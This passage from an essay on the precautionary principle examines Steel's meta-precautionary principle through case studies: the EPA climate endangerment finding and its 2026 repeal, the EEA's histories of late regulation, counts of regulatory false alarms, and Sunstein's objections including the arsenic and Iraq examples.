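Uncertainty can also keep a court from hearing a case. Massachusetts had to show that climate change was injuring it, and relied on the loss of coastal land. Chief Justice Roberts, in another dissent, pointed out that one of the state's experts predicted that the sea would rise 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, while the computer program used to map the coast had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum error of 70. He thought the predicted loss too speculative for a court to consider. The majority replied that the state could show that it would lose land without knowing the exact boundaries of the loss. If one more justice had agreed with Roberts, the Court would not have considered whether uncertainty excused the EPA's inaction.

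### The endangerment finding

The ruling did not make the EPA act quickly. In December 2007 its staff emailed a draft finding to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. The agency instead asked for public comments in July 2008, and a new administration completed the finding in December 2009.

In EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases Under Section 202(a)* (2009), the Administrator concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. She interpreted the law as a sliding scale, on which a minor harm must be likely to count as endangerment but a catastrophic one can count "even if the likelihood is small". For example, she found that even a low probability of more destructive hurricanes was enough to endanger coastal communities. She gave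 less weight to weaker evidence, such as that on pollen allergies, but didn't wait for more evidence before making her finding.

Some commenters complained that this presumed a pollutant harmful until proven safe. The EPA replied that the burden of proof remained with the agency. When Congress revised the law in 1977, a committee had described it as a middle road between demanding nearly impossible proof from the regulator and making polluters prove their emissions safe. Another commenter argued that the scientific uncertainties were so profound that the EPA should hold a formal hearing, with the evidence on the record and a right of appeal. The EPA refused because the law did not require a hearing and the agency had already relied on peer-reviewed assessments.

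The sliding scale passes the five-step test because it lets the Administrator act on a serious threat before scientists have confirmed a model. But it doesn't require her to find endangerment when there is a small chance of catastrophe, so a reluctant successor could decline to do so given the same chance. Steel's principle excludes rules that prevent action, so a rule that leaves action to an official's judgment complies with it even if the official never acts.

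In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding, rejecting the argument by industry groups and several states that the science was too uncertain to support it. The judges said that a precautionary law does not require the agency to wait for certainty.

### The repeal of 2026

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, partly on the grounds of scientific uncertainty. It relied on a report by five scientists whom the Energy Department had chosen. According to *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, a brief from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the agency concluded that the 2009 assumptions were "unduly pessimistic" and that predictions of warming and its effects were significantly uncertain. The National Academy of Sciences disagreed, saying that the evidence had grown stronger since 2009. In January 2026 a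 federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees by working with the group in secret and without a fair balance of views.

The EPA finished repealing the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 and left out the scientific argument. Officials wrote that their reading of the law meant they could not "resolve remaining scientific controversies", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*. In E&E News' *3 things to watch in EPA’s endangerment repeal*, the lawyer Jeff Holmstead suggested a practical motive, since keeping the argument would have obliged the agency to answer a mass of scientific criticism first.

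Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) write in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal rests on three main claims: that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that Congress would have had to give the EPA such a large power more clearly, and that limits on American vehicles are costly and futile. They note that the agency made several of the same arguments in 2003, and that the Supreme Court rejected them in 2007.

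If the law doesn't give the EPA the authority to regulate, the five-step test doesn't count against the agency, because it cannot act however strong the evidence is. The principle would then apply to Congress, which could give the power to the EPA or to another body. But officials also relied on uncertainty when arguing that the law does not cover climate change, describing the causal relationships as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote". If a court accepted this argument, the limits of the statute would depend on how settled the science is.

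Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* describes the claim of futility, which is that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have only a negligible effect on global temperature. This argument for inaction does not depend on uncertainty, because confirming the estimate would not change the conclusion. Its weakness is that if the world's emissions came from fifty sources of equal size, no single source would make much difference to the temperature, so governments that required each source to matter by itself would regulate none of them. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 2007, when it said that agencies "whittle away" at large problems. It also noted that American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1999.

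EPA claims in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. Kranz and colleagues object that the agency did not do the analysis needed to compare the full costs and benefits of regulating vehicles.

Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on the day the EPA published the repeal, and a coalition of 24 states followed in March. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that some parties asked the court to postpone the main arguments while the EPA considered requests to reconsider. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for those arguments, a delay that a guest author criticized in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that favours the repeal. Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026) reports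 that on 5 October 2026 a panel of judges refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursued their case. The repeal therefore remains in force, and carmakers have no federal limits on greenhouse gases while the litigation continues.

### Two international opinions

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a firmer line in May 2024, after a group of small island states asked it what the United Nations treaty on the oceans requires governments to do about climate change. The treaty defines pollution to include substances that are "likely" to harm the sea. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions qualify and that governments must take all necessary measures against them. The judges said that science is crucial to deciding which measures are necessary, but that states must apply the precautionary approach where scientific certainty is lacking. They found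 this approach implicit in the treaty's definition of pollution, since it covers potential harm.

The tribunal's test is stricter than Steel's principle in one respect, since it requires governments to take precautions, while his principle only excludes rules that uncertainty can block. It is looser in another, because a state that reduced its emissions could satisfy the tribunal while keeping such a rule. The tribunal looked at what states do about the harm and left the choice of procedure largely to them.

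The International Court of Justice took a similar position in July 2025, when it included precaution in the care that states must take to protect the climate. It also held that the care required depends on a country's capabilities, so a poor state may do less than a rich one. Under both this opinion and the Rio Declaration, a lack of means can excuse inaction, but a lack of scientific proof cannot. Neither opinion is binding, although governments and national courts may cite them.

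Uncertainty matters more when a country asks for compensation. The judges at The Hague said an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between another state's wrongful act and its own loss. They thought this was possible for climate damage, though harder than for a local spill. Steel's principle does not conflict with this requirement, because the principle concerns protection against future harm, and a court may reasonably want more evidence before it orders one country to pay another. The drawback is that an island state could have a strong claim that other countries must take precautions but a weak claim to compensation for the land it loses.

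### Good reasons to wait

Some arguments for delay do not depend on uncertainty. Poor countries can argue that cheap energy saves lives now and that rich countries caused most of the warming, which is a strong reason for India or Nigeria to cut emissions later than Germany. Rich countries can argue that a country acting alone gives up its bargaining power and that factories may move abroad, but this supports conditional promises or a tax on imports better than it supports doing nothing.

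The best general case for delay concerns timing. In 1996 Wigley, Richels and Edmonds argued in *Nature* that the world could reach a given concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by cutting emissions little at first and more later. Power stations last for decades, so replacing them only when they wear out avoids scrapping useful equipment. Clean technology will probably become cheaper, and money not spent today can earn a return.

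Suppose a coal station has ten years of life left and emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a clean replacement costs $1 billion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1 billion paid in ten years is worth about $614 million today, so waiting saves about $386 million but adds 40 million tonnes of emissions. Leaving aside fuel and running costs, that is a saving of about $10 for each extra tonne, or about $17 if the price of the replacement halves in the meantime.

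A government that valued a tonne at $5 should therefore wait, and one that valued it at $51 should replace the station now. Steel's principle allows both decisions. Clean technology becomes cheaper partly because people buy it, however, so the price might not fall if everyone waited. This is still a serious case for delay, and it includes a date for acting. But a government can make it only by putting some value, however rough, on the damage. Officials who say the damage is too uncertain to estimate have no basis for claiming that waiting is cheaper.

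## Does history show that delay costs more than false alarms?

Steel's main argument for precaution is historical. In a passage that Boyer quotes, he writes that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems only after long and harmful delays, while "rushes to unnecessary and seriously harmful environmental regulation are relatively rare". He concludes that environmental policy needs a corrective to bring it closer to balance. Rules that delay action because of uncertainty make the imbalance worse.

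The argument generalizes from past cases, so it needs a reason to expect future cases to resemble them. Steel describes the typical case for precaution as a trade-off between a short-term gain, often for an influential party, and an uncertain or distant harm. The owners of a factory that makes solvents know what a restriction would cost them and can hire lawyers to fight it, while the people who will fall ill in twenty years do not yet know that they will. This imbalance persists, so governments whose rules require full evidence will probably keep acting late.

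The case for regulating sooner depends on two factual claims, that hasty regulation is less common than delay and that it does less harm. If it were as common and as harmful, regulating sooner would only replace one kind of mistake with another.

### Thirty-four case histories

The European Environment Agency collected 34 case histories in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). For the first volume, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what the costs and benefits of their action or inaction were, and what later officials could learn. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, effective action usually came years or decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century later.

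The regulation of leaded petrol was one of the longer delays. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. The Surgeon General called a one-day conference in May 1925, and senior public health scientists there warned against putting lead in motor fuel. A few months later his expert committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the industry then had a virtual monopoly on that research until the 1970s. The EPA first ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, 48 years after the conference. The committee's request for research was reasonable, but the research had no deadline, nobody had to make a decision when it ended, and the companies that sold the additive paid for it.

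British officials moved faster on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets identified as a new disease in 1986. In 1988 the government banned the feed that was spreading it, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from human food. But officials did not start research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves until 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the sheep disease many suspected was the source, did not begin until 1996. Meanwhile the government reassured the public that there was no evidence of danger to people, although nobody was doing much of the research that could have found any. In March 1996 it announced a probable link to a fatal human brain disease, which has since killed about 180 people in Britain.

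The two cases support Steel to different degrees. Uncertainty helped keep lead in petrol for decades, but it did not prevent the first measures against BSE. The failure in the BSE case was partly too little analysis, because officials treated the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

Political pressure also explains some of the delays. The agency's editors found that officials had effectively ignored warnings about asbestos, sulphur dioxide and the industrial chemicals called PCBs for short-term economic and political reasons. A decision rule that works with incomplete evidence doesn't help if ministers ignore its results. But there is some sign that uncertainty also caused delay. Regulators acted promptly against vinyl chloride, the pregnancy drug DES and the pesticide DBCP after only four to seven cases of very rare cancers or, with DBCP, of reduced sperm counts. The makers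 of vinyl chloride had plenty of influence too, but a cluster of a very rare disease is easier to trace to its cause than the diffuse damage done by lead, which has many other possible causes.

The agency's twelfth lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by reducing potential harm when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". This goes further than the meta-precautionary principle, because it specifies when officials should act. The editors rank "reasonable grounds for concern" as a stronger standard of proof than "scientifically based suspicion" but a weaker one than "balance of evidence" or "beyond reasonable doubt". Steel's principle rules out "beyond reasonable doubt" as a general requirement for action on serious threats, but it doesn't specify which of the weaker standards to use.

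The volumes cannot show that delay costs more than false alarms. The question about costs and benefits proved the hardest to answer, and the editors made no overall comparison, partly because they saw no credible way to reduce the pros and cons to a single figure. They also did not choose the cases to represent all warnings. Only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 ban on a toxic paint for boats. The editors of the first volume invited industry to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

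### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have published long lists of unnecessary scares. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked these lists in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 alleged false positives.

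Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. Their full list is in their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume.

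| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

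The four false positives were the cancer warning on saccharin, the long American reluctance to approve irradiated food, the extra maize planted in 1971 to offset expected losses from a crop disease that did little damage that year, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

The swine flu case shows that it may be sensible to act on an alarm that turns out to be false. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed that the vaccinated were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. The government suspended the programme, and the pandemic never came.

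The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, a $135 million programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 7 per cent. Many experts thought the chance was much higher, partly because every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided most of the injuries. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, when massive outbreaks began after people had received only a quarter of the doses.

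### How far the count can be trusted

The count undermines the critics' lists, which include the destruction of the ozone layer and the harm done by PCBs. But it doesn't mean that only 4 out of 88 precautions, or about 5 per cent, were mistakes. If we exclude the 11 cases where no regulator acted and assume that all 32 unsettled risks turn out to be harmless, the share rises to 36 out of 77, or 47 per cent. That is an upper limit, because regulators did not act in some of the unsettled cases and some of the risks will prove real. At least one unsettled risk has become less worrying, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

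The standard for a false positive is also hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If scientists can hardly ever certify that a substance is harmless, few precautions can count as mistakes. Missed hazards are easier to find because people fall ill, whereas after a ban there may be no exposed people left to study.

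Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. The researchers list BSE and its human form as unsettled, although the agency had already used BSE as an example of delay. They concede that others might sort some of the cases differently.

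A more basic limitation is that the study examines whether a risk existed, not whether the regulation was worth its cost. A restriction that cost $50 million per life saved would not count as a false positive if the hazard was real. Steel's claim is about "unnecessary and seriously harmful" regulation, so a count of nonexistent risks covers only part of it.

The agency's case histories have a similar selection problem. Suppose 1,000 products show some early sign of danger and 50 turn out to be disastrous. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find an early warning every time. A regulator who restricted every product with such a warning would have stopped those 50, but also 950 harmless ones. By the formula for weighing the two mistakes, this would be worthwhile only if each missed disaster did more than 19 times as much harm as each needless restriction. Leaded petrol probably met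 that condition, but many products would not.

### Medicines and reactors

The critics' lists mostly contain scares about products people were already using. They are unlikely to include a drug that reached patients two years late, because few people know it could have saved them. Among the four false positives, only food irradiation involved withholding approval. Hansen and Tickner think this did consumers little harm because better hygiene was an alternative. But they also cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year, so the harm was not obviously small.

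A false alarm can do harm even when regulators don't act on it. Hansen and Tickner list Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, among the alarms on which no regulator acted. Its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although the evidence did not support the claim that the drug caused them. The same combination of ingredients returned 30 years later.

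The best evidence on slow drug approval comes from a 1992 law under which American drug companies pay fees so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. In 2008 the economists Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found unsafe had taken away no more than 56,000. By these estimates, the older, slower procedure lost more years of life than it saved. But slow review also prevented a disaster in the United States in 1960 and 1961, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on thalidomide while the drug was harming thousands of unborn children in other countries.

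These cases count against the idea that caution about new products is always safer, but not against the meta-precautionary principle, which also applies to rules that hold back a useful drug, as it did with the vaccine in an epidemic. People lived longer after the 1992 law made the agency answer sooner without formally lowering its standard of evidence.

Nuclear power is a harder case for Steel. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months, and nearly all stayed shut for years. Utilities burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. In 2019 Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600.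 Another study had projected about 130 eventual cancer deaths from the accident's radiation, although the evacuation also killed many people.

The estimate omits the benefit of the shutdown, a lower risk of another accident. To save lives on balance, the shutdown would have had to remove, for example, a one in ten chance of an accident that would kill 46,000 people. That risk seems implausibly high. The government could also have avoided some of the deaths by subsidizing heating while keeping the reactors closed. Germany closed reactors after the same accident, and the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

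Hansen and Tickner reject nuclear power as an example of excessive precaution, but their argument concerns the United States. Utilities there were already cancelling reactors for financial reasons before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978. This is good evidence against the claim that fear alone stopped American construction, but it doesn't apply to the Japanese shutdown or account for the deaths from the coal that American utilities burned instead.

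The record may therefore show too much delay in one field and too much caution in another. Shimizu (2021), in *歴史的偏りの矯正としての予防原則* ("The precautionary principle as a correction of historical bias"), argues that Steel's defence implies that the principle applies differently in different fields, because the bias it corrects differs between them. He points out that this creates a difficulty when a case belongs to two fields with opposite biases. Spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes could be such a case, if environmental agencies have tended to restrict pesticides too late and health agencies to approve treatments too slowly.

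### The dispute over side effects

The Japanese study is an example of risk trade-off analysis, which looks for the dangers that a precaution creates. Steel calls this analysis "clearly biased against environmental regulation" because, in his view, its users look only for harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones. He adds that it usually works as a recipe for arguing against rules that protect health.

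An analyst who counts only a regulation's harmful side effects can miss most of its value. American legislators limited sulphur dioxide in 1990 mainly to reduce acid rain, but the limits also cut pollution from fine particles, which damage people's hearts and lungs. In 2005 Chestnut and Mills estimated the programme's benefits at about 40 times its costs, mostly from the reduction in fine particles.

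Manson replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that this objection applies to the people who have used risk trade-off analysis, not to the method. He notes that Steel himself makes this distinction elsewhere, in answering an author who accused risk analysts of serving industry and considering too few alternatives. Steel answered that she had criticized common practices, not the attempt to quantify risk. Manson asks why the same distinction should not apply to risk trade-off analysis.

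Manson is right about the method, since an analyst can list good side effects as well as bad ones. Steel needs a similar method, both for his consistency requirement and because he cannot show that seriously harmful regulations are rare without looking for the harm they do. Steel's complaint still matters as a description of practice. If agencies must investigate every danger of a regulation but none of its incidental benefits, they will regulate too little and too late.

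Defenders of precaution can be one-sided too. Hansen and Tickner argue that all four false positives led to useful innovation or research, such as better disease surveillance after the swine flu programme. They may be right, but the government could have paid for surveillance without vaccinating 40 million people.

### What would settle the question?

Munthe argues in his review essay that Steel doesn't establish that there was a historical error to correct, and that it is very uncertain whether applying Steel's principle would have made things better. To call a delay an error, one needs a view about how much people should give up to avoid a given risk. This matters less for leaded petrol, where almost any plausible view leads to the same verdict, than for a weak carcinogen that is expensive to replace.

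Better evidence could answer the factual part of the objection. Researchers would have to choose cases by their early warnings, regardless of how they turned out. For instance, they could list every chemical first found to cause tumours in American government tests during the 1980s and follow each one for 30 years in countries that restricted it early and countries that did not. Illness in the countries that waited would show the harm caused by delay. In the countries that acted, researchers would count the price of substitutes, any harm the substitutes did and the loss of useful products.

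Random sampling is feasible. In 2005 Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 to compare how strictly Europe and the United States regulated them. They did not check whether the risks proved real, but someone could do that with a similar sample.

Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, compares regulatory decisions to diagnostic tests. A doctor wants to know what share of sick people a test detects, what share of healthy people it clears, and how common the disease is. Researchers could measure the same three things for a decision rule, using real hazards and harmless products, and then add up the harm from missed hazards and from false alarms.

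A test of the meta-precautionary principle itself would also need to compare procedures that can stall with procedures that always produce an answer, at about the same standard of evidence. The American drug law of 1992 comes close to providing such a comparison, and California's quick assessments of carcinogens may provide another. If the procedures that always produced an answer did more total harm across many such comparisons, that would be strong evidence against Steel.

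Such a study would be least useful for catastrophes, which are too rare to sample. According to Boyer, Steel's historical argument supports a version of the precautionary principle about catastrophes that have a plausible mechanism. But most of the historical record concerns smaller, recurring hazards, such as toxic chemicals. Regulators who use that record to prepare for a catastrophe have to assume that a rule that delays action on a solvent will also delay action on something much worse.

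## Is the principle too thin to guide anyone?

Critics say the precautionary principle is either empty or self-contradictory, depending on how one reads it. Steel calls this the dilemma objection. On the weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction against serious threats, and critics reply that no sensible person ever thought it did. A principle that nobody could disagree with would not help anyone set a limit for arsenic, however well history supported it. On the strong reading, governments must take precautions against every serious and scientifically plausible hazard. Critics reply that precautions are hazardous too, so the principle often forbids the measures it calls for.

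Cass Sunstein is the best-known advocate of the objection. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weak versions of the principle "unobjectionable and important" and compares them to buying smoke detectors and wearing seat belts, which people do although they will probably never have a fire or a crash. He objects instead to a strong version, under which a government must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He argues that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

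Clarke argues in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that weak versions of the principle may suit regulators but hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis, while strong versions do differ but lead to paradox. The meta-precautionary principle has almost the same wording as the weak versions, so the objection that it is empty is a more serious problem for Steel than the objection that it is paradoxical.

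### Does anyone reject the principle?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein later argued that the weak version has no force because everyone already complies with it. But people can break rules they accept. Nearly everyone agrees that lying is wrong, and the rule is useful because many people lie anyway. Whether the principle has force therefore depends on what agencies do. American officials did not comply with it in 2006, when they gave no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions because the estimates varied too much.

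Steel also replies that the charge of triviality equates uncertainty with a lack of complete certainty, which hardly anybody openly demands. He uses the word more broadly, so the principle also forbids waiting indefinitely for a well-tested predictive model. Many serious people think a government should wait for one, or at least for well-founded probabilities. Steel describes cost-benefit analysis as allowing a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. A supporter of President Reagan's 1981 order on cost-benefit analysis could defend that demand on the grounds that it protects firms and consumers from rules made in a panic and forces agencies to explain themselves. The principle is not trivial, because such a person would reject it.

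Munthe, who criticizes much else in Steel's book, accepts this reply. He agrees that the principle conflicts with existing proposals for managing risk and so makes a practical difference.

Everyone agrees about smoke detectors, but that agreement doesn't support excluding a method that waits for tested estimates of climate damage. A defender who appeals to everyone's agreement with the weak claim, and then draws consequences from Steel's stronger one, has changed the meaning of "uncertainty" partway through the argument. So Steel's principle isn't trivial, but he needs an argument for it that doesn't depend on everyone already believing it.

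### Complying while doing nothing

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a different complaint, that a government could comply with weak versions without ever taking a precaution. The five-step test for decision rules confirms this. For example, a government could comply while still allowing a pesticide that scientists have some evidence causes cancer, even if an affordable substitute exists.

| Decision rule | While the evidence is incomplete | Once scientists confirm it | Does uncertainty cause the inaction? |
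|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict a product | No restriction | No restriction | No |
| Restrict a product only if it threatens voters in marginal seats, where few people use this one | No restriction | No restriction | No |
| Restrict a product only on proof of harm | No restriction | Restriction | Yes |

The principle excludes only the last rule, waiting for proof, which is the best of the three for the people at risk because the agency will at least act when proof arrives. The principle allows an agency never to restrict anything, as long as its refusal has nothing to do with uncertainty.

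Steel intended the principle to work with the tripod and proportionality, which determine the choice of policy. But a legislature that disliked regulation could define serious harm in the tripod as human extinction alone, and nothing in Steel's account would require it to care more about cancer. The concern for health has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute that orders an agency to protect the public. The principle then prevents the agency from postponing that duty until the science is complete.

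One could strengthen the principle to exclude the first two rules. For example, a government might accept a rule only if, for every serious threat, the rule would recommend an affordable precaution on some evidence short of a tested model. But lawmakers would then have to weigh health against money to decide what is affordable, and Steel's principle leaves that question open.

Even without that addition, the principle makes it harder for officials to hide their reasons. Voters can punish a minister who says that a pesticide stays on sale because farmers' profits matter more than the risk of cancer, but they find it much harder to punish one who says that the government is waiting for more research. Still, critics are right that the principle does not select an action.

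### A rule that always gives an answer

Expected utility theory is a harder test because it is a serious theory of rational choice. It works like cost-benefit analysis but measures outcomes by how good they are (their utility) instead of by money. If the probabilities are personal (the decision-maker's own degrees of belief), the rule always gives an answer, and it passes the five-step test for the same reason as a cost-benefit analysis that accepts guesses.

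The rule's success depends on how officials form their beliefs. Suppose an agency gives any unproven harm a probability of 1 per cent. In the earlier pesticide example, keeping the pesticide then has an expected utility of −0.2 and switching −4, so the pesticide stays on sale. If toxicologists had estimated the probability at 30 per cent, the agency would have switched. The lack of an estimate therefore caused the inaction, even though the agency could still calculate expected utilities. Anyone who applies the test has to count the agency's way of filling in missing probabilities as part of its decision rule.

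The philosopher Greg Bognar suggests a more principled way to fill these gaps, by treating all the possibilities as equally probable when there is no information about them. He argues that this matches Gardiner's restricted maximin rule wherever that rule applies and also works elsewhere, so regulators don't need maximin as a precautionary principle. But the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, scientists held three opinions about adding iron. If each has a probability of one third, the expected value is −9 for adding iron and −8 for doing nothing, so the authorities should do nothing.

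Now suppose the scientists who think iron would save the lake belong to two schools, one expecting it to bind phosphorus and the other sulphide. That makes four opinions. If each has a probability of one quarter, the expected value is −8 for adding iron and −9 for doing nothing, so the authorities should add it. The lake and the consequences of each choice are the same as before. The meta-precautionary principle allows this method too, since it gives an answer both times.

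Boyer-Kassem regrets that Steel does not relate precaution to risk aversion, a standard idea in decision theory. In his example, a person can either lose €1 for certain or take an even chance of winning or losing €10,000. The gamble is better by €1 on average, but a cautious person pays the €1. Expected utility theory can represent her caution. If she has €20,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, paying gives her a utility of 141.4 and gambling an expected utility of 136.6. Peterson, a philosopher who rejects precautionary decision rules, has argued that a consistent precautionary principle would be no different from older rules for risk-averse people.

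Defenders answer that the older rules allow caution without demanding it. A reckless government could value every euro equally and take the gamble without violating expected utility theory. This is a fair defence of the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, but not of the meta-precautionary principle, which demands no particular degree of caution either. Clarke is therefore right that an honest user of personal probabilities can comply with Steel's principle without being any more cautious than a cost-benefit analyst. Steel calls the principle the most fundamental part of precaution because it constrains the other parts, but it does not itself make a policy cautious.

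### Risks on both sides

Sunstein's argument about paralysis uses the same example as Steel, the limit on arsenic in drinking water. At the time, American officials were deciding whether to lower it from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the looser limit might cause over 100 deaths a year. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives.

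Spending that money might also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Economists disagreed about how much spending leads to one death. Sunstein cites estimates of $7 million, $15 million and $50 million, without endorsing any of them. At the lowest estimate, spending $200 million could lead to almost 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher bills would lead people to use private wells, which contain more arsenic. A rule against taking any risk with people's lives therefore forbids both limits.

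The meta-precautionary principle does not lead to this contradiction. It requires a rule for deciding about arsenic while toxicologists disagree and about water bills while economists disagree, and a single rule can do both. The problem arises when a regulator chooses a version that recommends particular precautions. Steel handles it with his consistency requirement, and Sunstein's figures show how that would work.

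| Reject a limit if | Limit of 50 | Limit of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could conceivably cost lives | Rejected | Rejected | Inconsistent |
| There is a plausible mechanism by which it could cost 20 lives a year | Rejected | Rejected | Inconsistent |
| There is a plausible mechanism by which it could cost 50 lives a year | Rejected | Allowed | Consistent |
| It could cost 20 lives a year through a kind of harm that doctors have documented in exposed people | Rejected | Allowed | Consistent |

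Under Steel's recipe, a regulator whose target is to avoid 20 deaths a year keeps that target and asks for better evidence, so she moves from the second version to the fourth. Doctors had documented cancers in people who drank water with much more arsenic in it, while economists still disputed whether regulatory spending causes deaths. A regulator with a target of 50 deaths could stop at the third version. Both regulators would choose the stricter limit, as the United States eventually did. With other numbers they would disagree, and they could not settle which target was right by appealing to consistency.

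The economist Alan Randall points out that Sunstein's argument also requires the risks on the two sides to be about equal. In the arsenic case, the worst outcomes Sunstein describes are about 100 deaths on one side and 30 on the other. The worst outcomes may be much closer for an untested drug and the disease it is supposed to treat. If every version of the principle that recommends withholding the drug also recommends supplying it, Steel's account justifies neither, and officials have to decide on other grounds.

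Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by arguing that harming people is worse than failing to help them. On that view, a government should worry more about a dangerous chemical than about the benefits people lose when it is banned. Steel objects that regulating is also something a government does. The duty not to harm people would therefore apply to the side effects of a ban, while the case for the ban would rest on the usually weaker duty to protect them.

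### Precaution and the invasion of Iraq

Sunstein suspects that the principle seems to give clear advice because people notice some risks and overlook others. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, and people then pay little attention to how probable they are. He writes that during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some precautions probably increased people's risk, for example by making them drive further.

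In September 2002, as the American and British governments prepared to invade Iraq, the American National Security Strategy called for attacks on potential enemies whose abilities and intentions were uncertain, before any threat was imminent. Wiener and Jessica Stern argue that this applied the precautionary principle to terrorism, since "rogue" states now had to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. *The Precautionary Principle* (Runciman, 2004) examines a March 2004 speech in which Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended the war. Blair said that politicians had to confront the threat "whatever the political cost", because the possibility of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction was too awful to contemplate.

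Patterson and McLean, in *Misleading and dangerous*, deny that the Bush administration embraced the principle, citing its hostility to precaution in environmental policy. That is good evidence of what officials believed, but an argument can have a precautionary structure even if the person making it dislikes the name. The administration's argument fits the tripod. The harm was a terrorist attack with such weapons, the knowledge was intelligence that fell short of proof, and the precaution was an invasion.

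The meta-precautionary principle counts against anyone who said the governments could not act until their spies proved the weapons existed. It counts equally against anyone who ignored the dangers of the war because nobody could prove or measure them. Both sides could therefore appeal to the principle, so it favoured neither.

A minimum standard of evidence does not settle which of two opposing risks a government should act on. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that in November 2001 Vice President Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. If a government had applied the same minimum to Iraq, the dangers of the war would easily have met it too. A British parliamentary committee revealed in September 2003 that intelligence officials had warned before the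 invasion that it would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. They had also warned that if the Iraqi regime collapsed, chemical or biological material might reach terrorists, which was the harm the war was meant to prevent.

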